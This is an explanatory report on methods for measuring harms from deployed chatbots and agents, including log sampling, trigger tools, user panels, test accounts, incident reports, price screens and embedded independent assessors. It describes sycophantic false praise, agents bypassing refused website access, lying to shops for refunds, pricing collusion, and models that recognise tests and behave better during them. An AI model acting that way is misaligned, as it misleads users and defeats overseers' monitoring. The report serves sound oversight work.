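Both Claude studies could find harm among satisfied users because the researchers drew conversations at random instead of waiting for complaints. Other methods of active surveillance share this advantage, and some do not need a company's logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), compiled for NIST, lists obstacles to such work drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was often unclear even what to monitor.

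### Random samples of logs

To estimate how common a harm is, a company decides which conversations to include, such as all consumer chats in a given week. It then draws a sample in which every conversation has the same chance of selection, and a classifier labels each one. People read the conversations the classifier flagged and some it did not, and use the results to correct its count.

The correction can be large. Suppose that a chatbot gives harmful false praise in 0.1% of conversations. The classifier flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of all the others (its specificity). In a sample of 100,000 conversations:

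- 100 contain false praise, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the classifier wrongly flags 999 of them.

The classifier therefore flags 1,089 conversations, or 1.089% of the sample, and about 92% of its flags are false. A company that published 1.089% as its rate of false praise would overstate the problem almost elevenfold.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with imperfect medical tests and use the Rogan–Gladen correction:

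true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1)

= 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.1%

The numerator subtracts 1%, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. The denominator, 0.89, is the chance that it flags a harmful conversation minus the chance that it flags a harmless one.

When a harm is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity was 99% but the company believed it was 99.1%, it would estimate a rate of 0.21%, about twice the true one. If it believed 98.9%, the estimate would be below zero. People would have to read roughly 38,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, whereas in the study of disempowerment one person rated 50 conversations.

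Reading all the flagged conversations takes less work. Reviewers would find the 90 real cases among the 1,089 flags whatever the classifier's specificity, and at five minutes per conversation they would need about 91 hours. They would still not know how many cases the classifier had missed. The other 98,911 conversations contain only ten, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. Finding none would still leave room for as many as 300 missed cases, so the company could conclude only that the true rate was between 0.09% and about 0.39%. Researchers can also plant known cases and count how many the classifier finds, but planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

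These calculations assume that reviewers can recognise false praise. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference labels as a barrier to monitoring. Reviewers are especially likely to disagree when praise contains no factual error. To handle the disagreement, investigators could have two people label each flagged conversation independently and publish both results. If one reviewer accepts 90 of the flags and a stricter one accepts 45, readers can see that half of the total depends on how strict the reviewer is.

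Privacy is a serious objection to this method, because staff would read 999 harmless private conversations to find 90 harmful ones. Software can instead summarise groups of conversations, as Anthropic's tool Clio does, but Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary might show that many users asked about business plans without showing whether any of the plans deserved praise. Sharing logs with outsiders is harder, because the law may require users' consent and a company may have promised its business customers confidentiality.

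Some conversations are also inaccessible to any company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so there may be no central log to sample.

### Trigger tools for logs

Reviewers who read conversations at random spend most of their time on harmless ones. The hospital trigger tool reduced this waste by searching charts for clues before anyone read them closely. A version for AI would search every log for events that software can detect cheaply, then pass the matches to people who decide whether anyone suffered harm. It might use triggers such as these:

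- A chatbot reverses its answer after the user objects, although the user has given no new information.
- A website refuses an agent access, and the agent later obtains data from the same site by another route.
- A pricing agent sends a competitor a message that contains a price.

None of these triggers depends on the user's mood. A search for words common in complaints, such as "misled", would mostly find people who were already unhappy and so repeat the bias of voluntary reporting. Some evidence supports the first trigger, because Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often in guidance conversations where the user pushed back. The last trigger would have matched the price proposals in the Andon Labs vending test, but it would not detect two petrol stations whose programs only track each other's prices.

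Each trigger also has innocent explanations. The user may have been right to object, the website may have accepted a valid password on the second attempt, and a wholesaler may quote prices to a firm that is both a customer and a competitor.

Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and a trigger matches 5,000 conversations, of which 400 are harmful. Reviewers would read 12.5 conversations for each harmful one they found, compared with 1,000 if they read at random. However, they would never see the other 600, so their count would be only a minimum. If a new model flattered people from the start instead of giving way under pressure, the number of reversals could fall while sycophancy increased. A company would need an occasional random sample to notice this.

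*Scheming in the wild* searched public posts in a similar way, partly because incident databases can take months to add a report. This kind of search needs no company logs, but it finds only what somebody noticed and chose to post.

A trigger tool can match only what the log contains. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give these to investigators on request. In the example of the competitor price spreadsheet, the chat might contain only the request and the finished file. The website's refusals would appear in the browser's records, which may be stored in another part of the system. Rao and colleagues report that such fragmented logging makes it hard to reconstruct what happened.

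### Following a panel of users

When a user asks a chatbot for advice on starting a business, the log usually ends before the business opens, so researchers have to ask the user what happened next. They could recruit a random sample of the chatbot's users, get permission to keep their conversations and interview them after, say, one, six and twelve months. The interviewers would ask about events, such as whether the person started the business, how much they spent and whether it is still open, because asking whether the chatbot misled them would reveal only the cases they had already recognised. Reviewers could then compare what happened with the advice in the transcript.

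The three-week experiment on social satisfaction followed users in a similar way, but financial losses may take much longer to appear. Rao and colleagues describe long-term tracking as costly but necessary for detecting delayed or diffuse effects. One workshop participant said that an organisation can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the usual review of research on people.

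A pop-up survey would be much cheaper, but another participant warned that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy, so it would miss the satisfied users the panel is meant to reach. Paying panel members to answer would help. Someone who had lost their savings might still leave the panel, so researchers would have to try to find out why people left.

Panels are better suited to common harms than to rare ones. If a chatbot's advice led one user in 1,000 to a serious loss each year, a panel would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one such case that year. It would also need a comparison group, because many businesses fail for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Researchers could randomly give some members a less agreeable version of the same assistant and compare the two groups' losses, but they would then need a much larger panel.

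An anonymous questionnaire could also cover rule-breaking that users know about. But researchers would need users to share their agents' logs to find cases where users benefited from rule-breaking they didn't know about.

A regulator could run a panel without a company's help if members supplied copies of their own conversations. The members' consent would solve only part of the privacy problem, because the partners, friends and colleagues they write about would not have agreed to take part.

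### Test accounts with known answers

Investigators can also pose as users. They open ordinary accounts and ask questions whose correct answers they know, once neutrally and once while suggesting a wrong answer. If a chatbot answers 90% of the questions correctly when asked neutrally and 70% when given the wrong suggestion, the 20-point drop measures how far it gives way to the user. This method doesn't rely on real users to notice anything or require anyone to read private conversations.

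There may be no correct answer about who is to blame for a quarrel, but investigators can describe the same events to a chatbot from each partner's side. If the chatbot tells each partner that only the other is to blame, it has contradicted itself. Investigators can show the contradiction without deciding who was right, which avoids much of the disagreement over what counts as sycophancy.

Testing an agent requires a counterparty. A regulator could set up a test shop, give the agent a delivery record showing that a parcel arrived, and ask it to get a refund. Because the regulator controls the shop, it would see exactly what the agent claimed. The regulator could test pricing programs in a simulated market in much the same way.

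The main weakness of posing as users is that it measures failures per test, not per real conversation. Suppose that a chatbot praises 20% of the bad business plans that investigators submit. If one real conversation in 1,000 contains such a plan, the chatbot gives false praise in 0.02% of all conversations. If one in 50 does, the figure is 0.4%. The tests alone can't show which is correct. New test accounts also have no history, whereas a real user may have confided in the chatbot for months. To reproduce that, investigators would have to maintain some accounts for a long time.

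Models may also recognise the tests. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. If a model flattered people less whenever it detected a test, the results would be too favourable.

AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model before release, with safeguards for users' privacy. According to OpenAI, this improved its estimates of risk and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the tools so that the model's actions have no real effects. A regulator does not have OpenAI's conversations, but it could adapt conversations donated by panel members or use WildChat, a large research collection of chatbot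 conversations. If a chatbot were more sycophantic in donated conversations than in closely matched tests, this would suggest that it was recognising the tests.

Independent researchers who pose as customers also risk breaking a company's terms of use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing.

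### Reports from relatives, clinicians and businesses

People other than a satisfied user may still notice the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and recommends inviting reports from several groups. It cites a study of an emergency department in which staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also found some. Sources of pesticide incident reports include farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories.

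Reporting can be nearly complete under good conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported to the authorities. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. These collisions are sudden physical events that nobody involved has reason to welcome. By contrast, a family that watches someone withdraw from their friends over several months may not realise that a chatbot is involved.

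People also need an obvious place to report. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The woman in Utah who complained to the FTC had first looked for an OpenAI phone number. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of many kinds of accident and passes them to the agency responsible. An equivalent for AI could accept a report from a relative who had no transcript, or from a shop that suspected an AI agent but couldn't prove it.

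An invitation alone would still produce voluntary reports. For active surveillance, the organisers would choose a sample in advance and collect an answer from everyone in it. They could ask 50 psychiatric clinics to question every new patient with psychosis about chatbot use and to report each month, even if they found no cases. Or they could ask 200 shops each to check 50 randomly chosen refund claims against delivery records. If 30 of those 10,000 claims were false and made by AI agents, the organisers could report a rate of 0.3% of all claims checked. Shops would first need a way to recognise agents, but Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature.

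Users whose agents lied for them may fear a penalty if they report it, as pilots do when they report their own mistakes. Wei and Heim attribute the success of aviation's confidential reporting system partly to the fact that NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines. They also note that few reporting systems manage to both encourage learning and punish those responsible, because the two goals require different rules. A government that wanted users to admit to false refund claims might therefore need a confidential channel for them and a separate channel for shops that want the regulator to act.

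The aviation model does not always work in other industries. US railways have a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate readily, given how strongly they compete.

Companies that are required to report incidents may use loopholes to avoid doing so. When some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, companies didn't report thefts in which the key had been stolen too. An AI company could similarly exploit a vague definition of harm by classifying flattery as a matter of style.

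Relatives can also be wrong, or have their own interests. A parent may blame a chatbot for an adult child's decision to move out, and a controlling partner could use a report to obtain the user's private conversations. It would be safer to treat such a report as a reason to investigate, without giving the person who made it access to the user's account.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

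An analyst with reports from two groups can estimate how many incidents neither group reported. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that clinicians report 200 incidents in which a chatbot reinforced a delusion and relatives report 150, with 30 incidents on both lists. The clinicians' list therefore includes 30 of the relatives' 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is

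200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone could make the estimate nearly 30% too high or too low.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. This would be untrue if relatives who reported an incident also took the user to a doctor. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. Missed matches have the opposite effect, and stronger privacy protection can make them more common. If the reports were anonymous and the analyst recognised only 15 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 2,000.

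Existing AI incident databases are poor candidates for this method because they draw on the same news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three of them and found 9,705 articles, with every entry based on public coverage. The databases also share gaps in coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* depend heavily on who publishes, and a single research site supplied its largest block of records.

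Even two independent lists cannot account for harms that neither could contain. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 incidents that clinicians or relatives might notice, another 9,000 users had developed false beliefs that caused no visible crisis. The lists would still contain 200 and 150 incidents and share 30, so the estimate would still be 1,000, although the true total would be 10,000. More reports from the same two groups would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10,000.

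Capture-recapture can estimate how many detectable incidents went unreported. Finding the undetected ones requires a method that does not depend on anyone having noticed them, such as reviewing a random sample of logs.

### Price screens for collusion

A price screen is a statistical search for markets in which prices behave as if firms were not competing. A competition authority collects frequent prices from many sellers, along with data on their costs. It can then look for prices that stay high when costs fall, or for rivals that match every price cut so quickly that nobody gains from making one. It can also compare similar markets with and without pricing software, as the researchers did for German petrol stations.

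Suppose that after pricing software arrives in a region, margins rise from 8 to 11 cents a litre at stations with a nearby competitor and from 12 to 12.5 cents at stations without one. Better demand forecasts might explain a rise of half a cent at both kinds of station. Weaker competition could explain the other 2.5 cents at stations with a nearby competitor, which would cost a driver who bought 1,000 litres a year there $25.

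A suspicious pattern does not prove collusion, since a new tax, a closed refinery or a change in demand could affect the two kinds of station differently. The authority would use the screen to choose which sellers to investigate, then test their software. If the programs learned to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms, the firms may not have broken the law, but the authority would at least know how much customers were losing.

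The method works best where prices are public and can be compared with prices from a period without the software. It is much weaker where businesses negotiate prices privately, and it could miss firms that divide a market between them, because each then has few direct rivals to compare it with.

### Outside assessors inside companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations work inside the companies, which could give independent researchers access to private company data.

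Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it could not publish all the relevant evidence because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require certain redactions.

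In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew they were relying partly on METR's judgement. These terms were still better than those for the June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) could publish only with approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

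OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that, because no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and some had to involve the company before talking in depth to employees it had not already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

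The assessors have published some of their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week unpaid project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can also explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

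These projects will probably reveal little about misbehaviour that pleases users. None of the announced projects would count how often ChatGPT praises a customer's bad business plan, for example. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. This could uncover agents that cheat to please whoever grades their work.

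With a different assignment, assessors could draw a random sample of customer conversations themselves, run a classifier with published definitions and check the flagged conversations on the company's computers. They would publish the size of the sample, the number of flags, how often reviewers agreed and the corrected rate. These numbers would reveal little about how the company trains its models, so it would have less reason to redact them as trade secrets. It might still resist, because the results could help people sue.

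Independent assessment on this scale is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also notes that there are no standards yet for what assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

### What a regulator could do without company logs

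A regulator without access to company logs could use test accounts, recruit a panel, invite reports and screen prices. It would need a company's cooperation or a legal power to demand data before it could sample or search the logs or place assessors inside the company.

Combining two of the independent methods could partly replace a log sample. Suppose that panel members donate 300,000 conversations and that 600 of them, or 0.2%, ask for an opinion on a business plan. Reviewers judge half of those plans to be bad, and test accounts show that the chatbot praises 20% of bad plans. The regulator could then estimate that the chatbot gives false praise for a business plan in

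0.2% × 50% × 20% = 0.02%

of conversations. The estimate would be wrong if panel members were unlike other users or the test plans were unlike real ones. But it would not depend on complaints, and the company could not veto it.

The table shows what each method could find. "Quiet rule-breaking" means that a system breaks a rule for the user's benefit without drawing attention to it.

| Method | Sycophancy | Collusion | Quiet rule-breaking | Possible without company logs? |
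|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random log sample | Gives a rate, if reviewers can agree on a definition | Only if pricing agents' logs are in the sample | Gives a rate, if the logs include agents' actions | No |
| Trigger tool | Finds reversals without new information | Finds messages to rivals about prices | Finds refused access followed by data from the same site | Only with public posts or donated logs |
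| User panel | Finds later losses and gradual effects | Unlikely to find it | Finds what users know and admit, or what their donated logs show | Yes |
| Test accounts | Find false answers and support for both sides of a quarrel | Find it in simulated markets | Find lies to a test shop | Yes |
| Invited reports | Find harm that relatives or clinicians can see | Find it if customers or competitors suspect it | Find false claims that a business can check | Yes |
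| Price screen | Cannot find it | Finds suspicious prices, even if programs exchange no messages | Cannot find it | Yes |
| Outside assessors | Could give a rate, if their assignment covers customers' conversations | Only if their assignment covers pricing agents | Find cheating in training and internal use | No |
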